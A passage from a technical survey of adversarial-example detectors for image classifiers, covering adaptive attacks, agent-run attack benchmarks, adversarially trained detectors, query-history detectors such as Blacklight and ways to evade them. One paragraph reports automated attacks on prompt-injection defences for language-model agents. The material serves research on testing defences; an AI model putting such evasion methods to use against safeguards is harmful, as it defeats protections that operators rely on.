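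SPAM's counts also change only in jumps, so the attackers first had to find a smooth approximation with usable gradients. Even then, they struggled to make an adversarial image look less suspicious than its original. The detector's AUC was almost exactly 50%, whereas the attacks on the other detectors pushed their AUC clearly below 50%.

The four signals have little in common, yet changing a few lines of the search defeated each of them. Bryniarski and colleagues still advise against applying the method blindly, since it is only one way to avoid perturbation waste and may be wrong for another detector. In their dense-layer test, for example, a tester who used only orthogonal steps with a budget of 0.01 would have reported that the detector stopped nearly two thirds of attacks, although selective steps succeeded 83% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may arise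 because orthogonal steps lose progress when the gradients agree.

Neither kind of step helps if the detector provides no useful gradient, as with NNIF's ranks. A detector trained on orthogonal attacks, like some in the next section, may also require a different approach.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Each of these results required experts to study one defence at a time, often with help from its designers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and others break them. If software could run adaptive attacks reliably, designers could find such failures before publication.

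In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well language-model agents can attack defences. An agent receives a defence's code and must write and run an attack that alters 1,000 images within a fixed limit on the size of the changes. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences, including detectors, and 24 simplified versions from a course on attacking defences. The researchers identified 211 suitable papers with public code but could reproduce only 46.

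They count a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy on clean images. This is easier than reducing accuracy to zero, which the attacks on the noise test and the four later detectors did. They also caution that a successful attack in the benchmark does not definitively break a defence, because they may have run some defences with poor settings.

In the March 2025 preprint, the best agent on published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and broke 11 of the 51 implementations, or about 21%. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The final version appeared at a conference in July 2025, and in it Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher figures:

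| Attacker | Published code broken (%) | Simplified versions broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best combination of agents | 37 | 87 |

The gap between the two columns suggests that much of the difficulty comes from messy research code. In the preprint, the best agent couldn't begin an attack on 20 of the 51 implementations because it failed to turn their code into a working function from an image to class probabilities. It got usable gradients for 22 implementations. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

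The agent also never managed to adapt its attack when a defence's gradients pointed in an unhelpful direction. That fits the view of Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, although the agent broke 37% of published implementations, which is more than that view would suggest. The figures come from models available by mid-2025, so they probably understate what newer agents can do. A defence may survive such an agent only because its code is hard to run.

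Two papers point to further progress in attacks, though on language models rather than image detectors. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents discovered attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests automated attacks against published defences for AI agents that read untrusted text, which may contain hidden instructions. Against one defence, DataFilter, its attack succeeded 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the best of four earlier methods. Against a stronger defence, Progent, the figures were 7.7% and 5.1%.

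## Detectors trained on attacks aimed at them

Most of the detectors described so far learned from natural images or from attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker who also targets the detector produces images unlike any in its training set. Several groups therefore train the detector on such images and generate new ones as the detector changes.

### Training in rounds

Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on attacks against the classifier's own current weights. The same idea works for a detector $g$ with weights $\phi$:

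$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(g_\phi(x),\text{natural}\big)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\phi(x+\delta),\text{adversarial}\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change $\delta$ that best evades the detector, usually with the condition that $\delta$ also fools the classifier. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the detector. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so each round of training runs a limited number of gradient steps against the current detector, labels the results "adversarial", and updates the detector.

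An invented example shows how training a detector on attacks aimed at it differs from training once on fixed attacks. Suppose a detector can measure the texture and shape of an image that the classifier calls a dog. The texture score is 0 for natural images and 5 after an ordinary attack. The shape score is 10 for dogs and 2 for cats, and the attacker's budget allows it to be raised by at most 3. A detector trained once on ordinary attacks can separate natural from attacked images by texture alone, so an attacker who knows this can evade it by removing the texture. The next round of training includes images without the texture, so the detector has to use shape. It can still reject altered cats, because their shape score is at most 5. But if the budget allowed an increase of 8, altered cats could score 10, the same as dogs, and further rounds of training would not help.

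The method also depends on the inner search. If the attack used in training misses a way past the detector, the detector never learns to block it.

### One detector for each class

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained a separate detector for each class. For example, the dog detector learns to accept natural images of dogs and to reject altered images of other classes. Metzen and colleagues had already tried to harden their 2017 detector with a form of adversarial training, but Yin and colleagues list that detector among those that a strong adaptive attack defeats.

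Ideally, the dog detector would train only on changes that make the classifier output "dog". Yin and colleagues drop that condition and let the attack search every change within the budget. The new training loss doesn't involve the classifier, and it is an upper bound on the original loss because the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller.

The detectors can be used in two ways. The integrated version labels the image with an ordinary classifier, then uses that label's detector to accept or reject the image. The generative version chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, without a separate classifier, and rejects the image if even that score is too low.

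Yin and colleagues tested their detectors more carefully than most. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the detector for aeroplanes had an AUC of 92.34 against 40 steps of PGD and 92.03 against 500 steps. Using ten random starting points made almost no difference. But AUC varied widely across the ten detectors, from 78.93 to 95.53, and Yin and colleagues selected the final weights by their performance on the test set, which can inflate the results.

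They also found that the step size of the training attack matters. They trained two detectors on attacks with a budget of 2/255, one using steps of a quarter of the budget and the other using steps of half.

| Test attack | AUC, trained on quarter-budget steps | AUC, trained on half-budget steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, each a quarter of the budget | 98.66 | 99.65 |
| 40 steps, each a twentieth of the budget | 98.92 | 88.48 |

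The detector trained on coarse steps looked better until the attack used fine steps. Yin and colleagues explain that coarse steps produce images that are essentially noise. A detector can easily tell these from natural images without learning anything useful about subtler changes.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked this defence independently. They had initially expected it to hold, because it was simple and its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' adaptive attack had a weak objective. Once the classifier mislabelled an image, the attack raised whichever score was highest among the detectors for wrong classes. If the classifier labelled the image "dog", the attack might raise the horse detector's score, even though only the dog detector determines whether the image passes.

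Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time, altered the input until the classifier gave that label, and then raised only that class's detector score. They ran 100 steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from the 30% the designers reported to 11% for the integrated version, and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered robust accuracy by only one more point, so they doubt that a better attack would achieve much more.

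This result is better than those for most of the detectors in the previous sections, which kept almost no robustness. The robustness is still poor for the amount of computation. The generative version runs ten networks for every CIFAR-10 image, and its 37% is below what adversarial training gives a single classifier with no detector. All the evidence for the "performance guarantee" that Yin and colleagues advertise comes from attacks that failed, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that nothing certifies the defence.

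### Training on orthogonal attacks

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) reports far stronger results with a single detector. The "guardian" is the detector, and the "treasure" is the classifier. The paper's method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and has two stages.

1. Train a standard image network to separate natural images from ordinary PGD images, for 20 passes through the data.
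2. Continue for another 20 passes. For each batch of 32 natural images, run an orthogonal attack on the classifier and the current detector together, combine the 32 results with the originals, and update the detector on all 64.

They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. The table gives averages over the six detectors, and an attack succeeds if it passes the detector at a 5% false positive rate.

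| Dataset | AUC before RADAR | AUC after | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 98 | 84 | 1 |
| SVHN | 0 | 99 | 98 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0 | 99 | 98 | 0 |

After the first stage, every detector had an AUC of 100 against ordinary PGD, but most had an AUC of about 0 against the orthogonal attack, far worse than guessing. This is clear evidence that training once on fixed attacks gives little protection. The second-stage figures are harder to believe.

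Lapid and colleagues used 100 attack steps with a step size of 0.03, in both training and testing. The step size is almost half of their perturbation budget, the same proportion as for the detector in Yin's experiment that looked strong but then failed against smaller steps. Their main results don't include an attack with much smaller steps, and the paper doesn't mention restarts.

Their detectors also did better as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time at some of the budgets they tried, but at most 5% of the time at 16/255. Every change allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one, so a well-run attack can't do worse with a larger budget. At least one detector must therefore be easier to evade at 16/255 than the main results suggest. An attack that succeeds less often as the budget grows is one of the warning signs that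 Athalye and colleagues listed for defences that hide their gradients.

Lapid and colleagues also report that, after RADAR, the attacker's loss stops falling within a few steps and stays orders of magnitude higher than before. They interpret this as resilience, but the same pattern would appear if the attack got stuck. Their formula for the orthogonal step has the same reversed projection as the one in the paper that introduced the attack, so anyone repeating the experiment should check whether the code has it too.

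At the 5% threshold, RADAR rejects one natural image in 20, which counts as an error under Tramèr's rule for detectors. The RADAR paper nevertheless claims to avoid any trade-off with clean accuracy because the classifier does not change. A simple next test would be to attack the trained detectors with several hundred small steps from many starting points.

### A second classifier as verifier

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report more modest results, which are easier to believe. They keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as an exact copy of it. An image's suspicion score is one minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.30, the score is 0.70. The detector rejects the image if its score exceeds the threshold for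 dogs, which is set to reject about 5% of clean images labelled "dog".

Training also uses what they call activation signatures. For each class, they select up to 256 activations in the classifier's late layers that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial images labelled as members. The signature records each activation's median $\mu_j$ over clean images and its typical spread $\rho_j$. With $K$ selected activations $a_j(x)$, the distance of an image from the signature of class $c$ is

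$$d_c(x)=\frac1K\sum_j h\Big(\frac{a_j(x)-\mu_j}{\rho_j}\Big),$$

where $h(q)$ is $q^2/2$ for values between −1 and 1 and $|q|-1/2$ beyond that, so that one extreme activation can't dominate. For example, suppose a signature has two activations with medians 4 and 1 and spreads 2 and 0.5. An image with activations of 5 and 2.5 is 0.5 and 3 spreads away from the medians. The two terms are 0.125 and 2.5, and the distance is 1.31.

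In each round, the attack looks for an image $u$ within 8/255 of a natural image with true label $y$. It has a wrong label $r$ as its target and minimises

$$\ell(f(u),r)-\ell(g(u),y)+0.05\,G(u,r).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ the classifier and $g$ the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the true one. The penalty $G$ is high if the image is at an unusual distance from the signature of class $r$, alone or relative to the other classes, compared with clean members of $r$. After seven steps, the verifier is trained to give the altered image its true label. Further terms keep its answers on clean images accurate and close to the classifier's. The signatures are not needed after training.

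This makes the verifier effectively an adversarially trained classifier, with a similar loss of accuracy. It classifies 85.70% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.43% for the original classifier. The training attack may also have a flaw like the one in Yin's test. Pushing the verifier away from "cat" may make it predict "horse", but an image that the classifier labels "dog" passes only if the verifier assigns "dog" a high probability.

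The next table shows the results, in percent and averaged over three training runs, against attacks on the classifier and verifier together. The bypass rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the detector accepts.

| Dataset | Attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 79.10 | 21.53 | 38.83 | 57.23 |
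| | CW, $L_2$ | 64.54 | 1.43 | 2.73 | 95.63 |
| SVHN | PGD | 80.80 | 24.80 | 41.73 | 56.90 |
| | CW, $L_2$ | 71.51 | 1.60 | 2.37 | 94.53 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 79.86 | 28.97 | 46.90 | 51.30 |
| | CW, $L_2$ | 87.87 | 47.23 | 62.00 | 37.60 |

STL-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The last two columns don't add up to 100 because the bypass rate uses the thresholds chosen in advance, which rejected slightly more than 5% of clean images.

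An ablation on CIFAR-10 isolates the effect of training against the attacker. Without this training, the AUC under PGD falls from 81.66 to 0.98, and the bypass rate, which is the share of adversarial images fooling the classifier that the system also accepts, rises from 53.80% to 99.80%. The training greatly improves detection, but the full system still accepts more than half of these images. The 53.80% is slightly better than the three-run average of 57.23%.

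The signatures do not help detection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed them and kept everything else, the average bypass rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.07% and the AUC rose to 83.24. Perhaps the extra penalty makes the training attack less effective, since the attack has only seven steps to optimize three objectives. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

The Carlini-Wagner attack differs from the training attacks in its budget as well as its norm, so the change of norm may not fully explain the detector's failures. The attack can make an $L_2$ change of up to 3.0. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every colour value by the full 8/255 allowed in training gives an $L_2$ distance of only 1.74. On a full-size STL-10 image of 96 by 96 pixels, the same change gives 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the images at that size, this may explain why STL-10 is the exception.

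Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran all of these attacks themselves, with 80 steps for PGD and 160 for Carlini-Wagner, and mention no restarts. Two other $L_\infty$ attacks that were not used to train the verifier had bypass rates within one percentage point of PGD's, which is mildly reassuring. But each attack targeted one wrong label chosen in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and would probably succeed more often. Vashagh and Razavi-Far have published their code, so others can check this, but the verifier and RADAR both appear to have been tested only by their designers so far.

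The same experiments included a simplified Mahalanobis detector, which ignores correlations between features. When it was attacked directly on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it missed every adversarial image. This supports the expectation that an attacker can follow the distance's smooth gradient towards the wrong class.

### Detectors tied to one network

When in use, the verifier needs only the label from the classifier. Many other detectors read the classifier's activations, so they may stop working when the classifier is replaced. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured this effect and tried to reduce it.

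The detector takes activations from four stages of the classifier, compresses each set to 128 numbers, and treats the results as four nodes of a graph, with links that depend on their similarity. A small network then uses the whole graph to detect adversarial examples. To adapt the detector to a new classifier, GraphRectify keeps this network and trains a new interface to it. For each image, it also runs the old classifier and uses the resulting nodes to make small corrections to the new classifier's nodes.

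The table gives the AUC under attacks on the new classifier and its detector together, averaged over CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10.

| Change of classifier | Old detector reused | New detector trained | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 44.4 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 31.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 14.1 | 78.1 | 85.0 |

Reusing the old detector unchanged was worse than guessing in all three cases. The attacks partly explain this. With MobileNetV2, a smaller type of network, the reused detector also received the new activations through random, untrained connections. Overall, GraphRectify reached 87.7, compared with 84.0 for a new detector, but it requires the defender to keep the old classifier and run it on every input. With only 1% of the training data, training a new detector worked better than GraphRectify.

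The detector-aware tests are less convincing than these averages suggest. GraphRectify trains only on attacks against the classifier. Training this way left RADAR's detectors and the verifier almost useless against an adaptive attacker, yet GraphRectify's AUC rises with the number of attack steps, from 83.6 for one step to 87.4 for 20, 88.5 for 40 and 91.2 for 100. The attacks differ in other ways too, but a one-step attack should not be more effective than a 100-step one, and this result is another of the signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

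A likely cause is that the objective adds the two losses with equal, fixed weights, which can lead to perturbation waste. Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that weak attacks can't explain the results, since the classifier's accuracy fell to 9%. That drop shows only that the attacks met the first of their two conditions, fooling the classifier. In *Learning to Verify*, the same researchers attacked a simpler detector that also reads activations, and 98% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 got past it.

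## Detectors that watch query histories or hardware signals

The attacks in the previous sections follow gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the classifier or a stand-in for it. Someone attacking an online service often has neither and can only submit images and read the answers. The attacker then has to estimate the gradient by trial and error. One common method submits $m$ copies of an image $x$, each with different random noise $\sigma u_i$, and computes

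$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the service reports for the wrong class. Noise that raises $p$ gets more weight, so $\hat g$ points roughly uphill. Other attacks need only the label and feel their way along the boundary between two classes. Both kinds usually take thousands of queries, many of them nearly identical.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting the search for an adversarial image rather than the finished image. Their "stateful" detector stores each account's past queries and flags the account if a new query is too close to its nearest neighbours among them.

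An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the service answered 322 of 328 queries and the attacker switched accounts after each of the six detections. With account switching, eight attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, the same as with no defence.

### Blacklight step by step

Blacklight, a detector from Li, Shan and colleagues, compares each query with all recent queries, whoever sent them. Comparing one ImageNet image with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes, so Blacklight stores short fingerprints of the queries instead.

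1. **Quantise.** Add a secret random number $s$ (the salt, different for each pixel value) to the pixel value $v$, and round down to a coarse scale: $\lfloor((v+s)\bmod 255)/q\rfloor$, with $q=50$. If $s=30$, the values 120 and 128 both become 3.
2. **Hash.** Write the image as one long row of numbers and take every run of 20 neighbours. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so 3,053 overlapping runs. A one-way hash function turns each run into a number that reveals nothing about the pixels.
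3. **Select.** Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint. An attacker can't predict which runs these will come from.
4. **Compare.** Reject the query if it shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

The 2020 version of *Blacklight* gives an upper bound on the chance that two images match. If $D$ of their $N$ hashes differ, $S$ is the fingerprint size and $T$ the threshold, the bound is

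$$\sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)}\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}\Big/\binom{N}{S}.$$

With the settings above, this is about 99.8% when 30% of the hashes differ and 0.1% when 70% do. The bound was close to the match rates measured on CIFAR-10.

One altered pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so it barely changes the fingerprint. If every value shifts by 3, only about one in 15 crosses a rounding boundary, but roughly three quarters of the runs contain at least one that does, so the two images would usually not match. Blacklight catches standard query attacks because their successive queries are even closer together than this.

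Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on eight attacks and four image datasets. It first detected an attack after two to eight queries on average, or 18 to 42 for the slow Boundary attack, which starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, HopSkipJump (HSJA), a faster version of Boundary, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image after an average of 1,205 queries.

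Blacklight's developers also tried to evade it. In their most informed attack, the attacker knew every setting except the salt and changed at least one pixel in each run of pixels. These queries passed the detector, but the added changes were so large that the model's answers no longer guided the attacker's search, and the success rate stayed at 0%. Attacks that were allowed larger changes to the image did better. At four times the usual limit in their tests, Blacklight detected only 40% of HSJA attacks on CIFAR-10.

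### Storage and false alarms

Each fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so storing fingerprints for a million queries takes about 2 gigabytes. A service that receives 300 million images a day, which Li, Shan and colleagues cite as Facebook's volume, would need about 480 gigabytes for each day of history. Checking a CIFAR-10 image against a million fingerprints took 4 to 8 milliseconds, while the classifier itself took 50 milliseconds. The Chen detector took 12 seconds when it searched all accounts together.

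The defender has to clear the stored queries periodically, so an attacker can stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest such attack on CIFAR-10 would take 1,092 days. With hourly resets, which would cut storage by a factor of 24, the same number of cycles would take about 45 days.

When Li, Shan and colleagues submitted a million ImageNet photographs, Blacklight rejected 0.37% of them. It rejected 1.74% of frames from YouTube videos of celebrities. The researchers had already removed exact duplicates, about 6% of the video frames, although real users do submit the same picture twice. A service could handle exact duplicates by returning the earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because a fixed surveillance camera produces them all day, and rejecting them would make the classifier useless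 for its footage.

### Finding the distance that passes

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack strategy called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker first submits test queries with different amounts of noise and uses the rejections to estimate how far apart two queries must be to count as unrelated. The attacker then runs an ordinary query attack with its noise set to that level, which means choosing the smallest $\sigma$ in the formula for $\hat g$ that the service accepts. A larger $\sigma$ makes the gradient estimate less precise, but the attack can still make progress if the estimate is right on average.

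Each rejection helps the attacker, so a defender might prefer to return misleading answers. Li, Shan and colleagues considered this but chose rejection, because false answers take more computation and the defender must avoid giving valid ones by mistake. Lowering the match threshold would force the attacker to use more noise but also cause more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors and analyses how this trade-off affects an attack's progress.

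In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) ran OARS against Blacklight on 20 images per dataset, with a limit of 50,000 queries. OARS succeeded on seven ImageNet images with HSJA and eleven with Boundary, but on no CIFAR-10 images. The samples were small and the researchers mainly wanted to test their own detector, so a more careful attacker might do better.

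Lee, Fang and Chang also evaded Blacklight without much probing. During a Boundary attack, they added or subtracted 50 at one random pixel in every run of 20. Over the image, this noise has a root-mean-square size of about 11 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.044 if values run from 0 to 1, which is within the $L_2$ budget of 0.05 that Li, Shan and colleagues allowed. However, Li, Shan and colleagues' own version of this attack never succeeded. Lee, Fang and Chang show one successful image but give no success rate.

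### Using the order of the answers

Lee, Fang and Chang propose a detector with two phases. Phase 1 resembles Blacklight but rounds more coarsely, with a step of 80, and adds randomness to the rounding. It groups similar queries instead of rejecting them. Once a group has at least 15 queries, phase 2 examines their soft labels, which are the probabilities the classifier gave to the class it predicted for the group's first query. These probabilities should drift during an attack, because each query builds on earlier answers, but vary without a trend for stills from a camera.

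Phase 2 measures this with the Ljung–Box test,

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries and $\hat\rho_k$ the correlation between soft labels that are $k$ queries apart. If 15 soft labels fall steadily from 0.90 to 0.62, then $\hat\rho_1=0.8$. With $h=1$, $Q$ is 11.7 and the p-value 0.0006, well below the detector's threshold of 0.025. If the labels fluctuate and $\hat\rho_1$ is 0.1, the p-value is 0.67.

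They mixed the opening queries of five kinds of attack with random photographs and camera stills. The table gives the average rates in percent. "Tuned" is Blacklight with settings chosen to maximise its overall accuracy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, true positives | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, true positives | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 97 | 31 | 91 | 42 |
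| Blacklight, tuned | 67 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Two phases | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 |

Camera stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 natural images, which explains most of Blacklight's false alarms. In a second test, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences of successive stills on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet. The new detector flagged none of them and still caught every attack sequence. Phase 2 appears to prevent false alarms on successive stills, at least for this kind of footage. The detector's storage peaked at about 25 megabytes because it discards old groups. An attacker might exploit this by submitting groups of decoys until the detector discards the group from the real attack.

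### Is the noise needed for evasion excessive?

Lee, Fang and Chang argue that an attacker can evade phase 1 only with so much noise that the attack becomes pointless. In their own experiment, which used OARS with HSJA and Boundary on 20 images per dataset, no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail on all 20 images about 5% of the time. The query limit was also tight, since Boundary needed 30,000 to 35,000 queries without any defence, and they accept that a longer attack might succeed.

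They do not define how much noise is excessive. For HSJA, OARS selected random changes of up to 13.7 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet, about twice the common budget of 8/255 if they are on the 0 to 255 scale. In root-mean-square terms, these changes are about 0.03 and 0.04, again below the 0.05 that Li, Shan and colleagues allowed. Lee, Fang and Chang write that more noise is actually needed, because the random rounding makes OARS select too little, but they don't measure how much. With ordinary rounding, OARS selected 14.9 and 20.0, not much larger.

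Another flaw in the argument is that noise in the queries need not remain in the final image. This noise makes the search slower and less precise, but a person may never see the queries, and the distance that matters for the attack is between the final image and the original. Lee, Fang and Chang write in their discussion that OARS produces adversarial examples, though very noisy ones, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 0%.

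No experiment targeted phase 2. The detector accepts repeated noisy copies of one image as harmless by design, but the attack at the start of this section sends such copies to estimate a gradient. Their soft labels have no trend within a batch, whatever order the attacker sends them in. An attacker could therefore try large batches with few steps between them, or mix in filler queries to weaken the correlation. These attacks would test whether phase 2 still detects the drift from one batch to the next.

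### Attacks that leave no trail

A detector that watches query histories cannot catch an adversarial image that the attacker made elsewhere and submits once. The attacker can train a substitute model on varied images labelled by the service, use the substitute's gradients to make the adversarial image, and then submit only that image. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 transfer tests suggest that such images often fool the real classifier. An attacker who has stolen a copy of the classifier can make the image without sending any queries.

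Li, Shan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training, in which case the classifier provides all the protection against transferred examples. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had earlier suggested combining their detector with a defence against such examples. In one CIFAR-10 test of Blacklight with adversarial training, a substitute attack from an earlier paper never succeeded.

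An attacker can use many accounts to evade detectors that keep a separate history for each account. This does not defeat Blacklight as long as all the queries reach the same store. But if a company runs several separate copies of a service, or sells devices that contain the classifier, an attacker can spread queries across them so that no single store receives them all.

### Reading a chip's power consumption

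A detector can check a hardware signal for every input, even one sent only once. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, measure the power that a microcontroller draws while it runs a small network. Their method is meant for a device owner who licenses the network as a sealed program and can't inspect its activations. The owner puts a resistor in the supply line and records the voltage across it, which varies with the chip's computations.

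To set up AdvScan, the owner records the hardware signal while the network's last layer runs, using about 100 natural inputs per class, and keeps only a narrow band around 26.25 megahertz. For each class, the owner picks one recording at random as the template and correlates the others with it to find the normal range. AdvScan then correlates each new recording with the template for the predicted class and rejects the input if a t-test gives a p-value below 0.00001.

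In tests on two microcontrollers and three tasks (digits, CIFAR-10 and spoken commands), AdvScan missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms across 318,400 inputs. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner. Detection on the chip itself added about 1.6 milliseconds to the network's running time of 1 millisecond.

Two details of the method don't fit these results. The printed formula, $t=(\bar x-\mu_0)/(s/\sqrt n)$, tests the average of the natural correlations rather than a single new one. With $n=100$, it would reject well over half of all natural inputs, including one only half a standard deviation from the average, which would have a $t$ of 5. The code presumably divides by $s$ alone. The chips' converters take only about 5 million samples a second, too few to record a 26.25-megahertz signal directly, so the on-chip timing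 and the published accuracy may come from different setups.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan against an attacker who knew the detector and its threshold. The attacker started with a large change to an image and shrank it until AdvScan accepted the input. By then, the network always labelled the image correctly again. This is a weak adaptive attack because it used one image from each of two datasets and never optimised the change to make the power trace look normal.

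A stronger attack could reuse the method that defeated the noise test in *The Odds are Odd*. The attacker would pick a natural image of the wrong class and match its activations entering the last layer, where AdvScan measures power. If they matched exactly, that layer would do the same arithmetic for both images and should draw nearly the same power. Paul and Zuzak's threat model includes attackers with full access to the network, who could compute the necessary gradients without measuring any power.

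## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Attackers have evaded detectors based on pixels, hidden features, neighbours and noise, usually with a method tailored to the detector. Tramèr gives a reason to doubt strong claims about detection whatever signal a detector uses. He proved that anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to a distance $\epsilon$ can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to $\epsilon/2$. Robust classification has improved only slowly, so a very robust detector would be a breakthrough in classification too.

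The theorem concerns robust accuracy with detection. Treat the classifier and the detector as one system $f$ that outputs either a label or $\bot$, the symbol for rejection. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a natural image $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon.$$

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of natural images that the system labels correctly when unaltered, and either labels correctly or rejects under every alteration within the budget. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as a failure. An ordinary classifier can't reject anything, so it has to give every altered version the correct label $y$, and the measure becomes plain robust accuracy.

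### Building a classifier from a detector

Tramèr's classifier handles an input $\hat x$ in three steps.

1. Run the detector system on $\hat x$. If it outputs a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, look for an input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that it accepts, and use the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, take a natural image $x$ on which the detector system is robust at $\epsilon$, and let an attacker change it by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the system accepts the altered image $\hat x$, the label is right, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search in step 2 can't come up empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts $x$. The search may find some other input $x'$, but the triangle inequality limits how far that input can be from $x$:

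$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon.$$

The system gives the right label to everything it accepts within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so $x'$ has the label $y$. The new classifier is therefore robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the system is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$. It is also at least as accurate on clean images, because it keeps every label the system gives them.

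Suppose images are points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. A detector labels everything from −2 to 1 "cat" and everything from 9 to 12 "dog", and rejects the rest. It is robust at a distance of 8, because moving either image by up to 8 never reaches the other's region. A classifier can be built from this detector by giving each rejected input the label of accepted inputs within a distance of 4. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and finds only cats. If the attacker moves it to 5.5, the search covers 1.5 to 9.5 and finds only dogs. The classifier is robust up to a distance of 4, half that of the detector.

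The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver who gets 011 knows there was an error, and the code detects up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. To correct an error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message, 111, which is right only if at most one bit flipped. In Tramèr's construction, the clean image corresponds to the valid message and the adversarial image to the corrupted one.

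Detection has an advantage over classification, and the factor of two accounts for it. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can defeat any classifier by turning every MNIST digit grey, but a detector can reject grey images. A detector robust at 0.5 implies only that a classifier robust at 0.25 exists, and at that budget the digits are still distinguishable.

### Building a detector from a classifier

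Tramèr also proved the converse, by building a detector from a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within $\epsilon/2$ of it.

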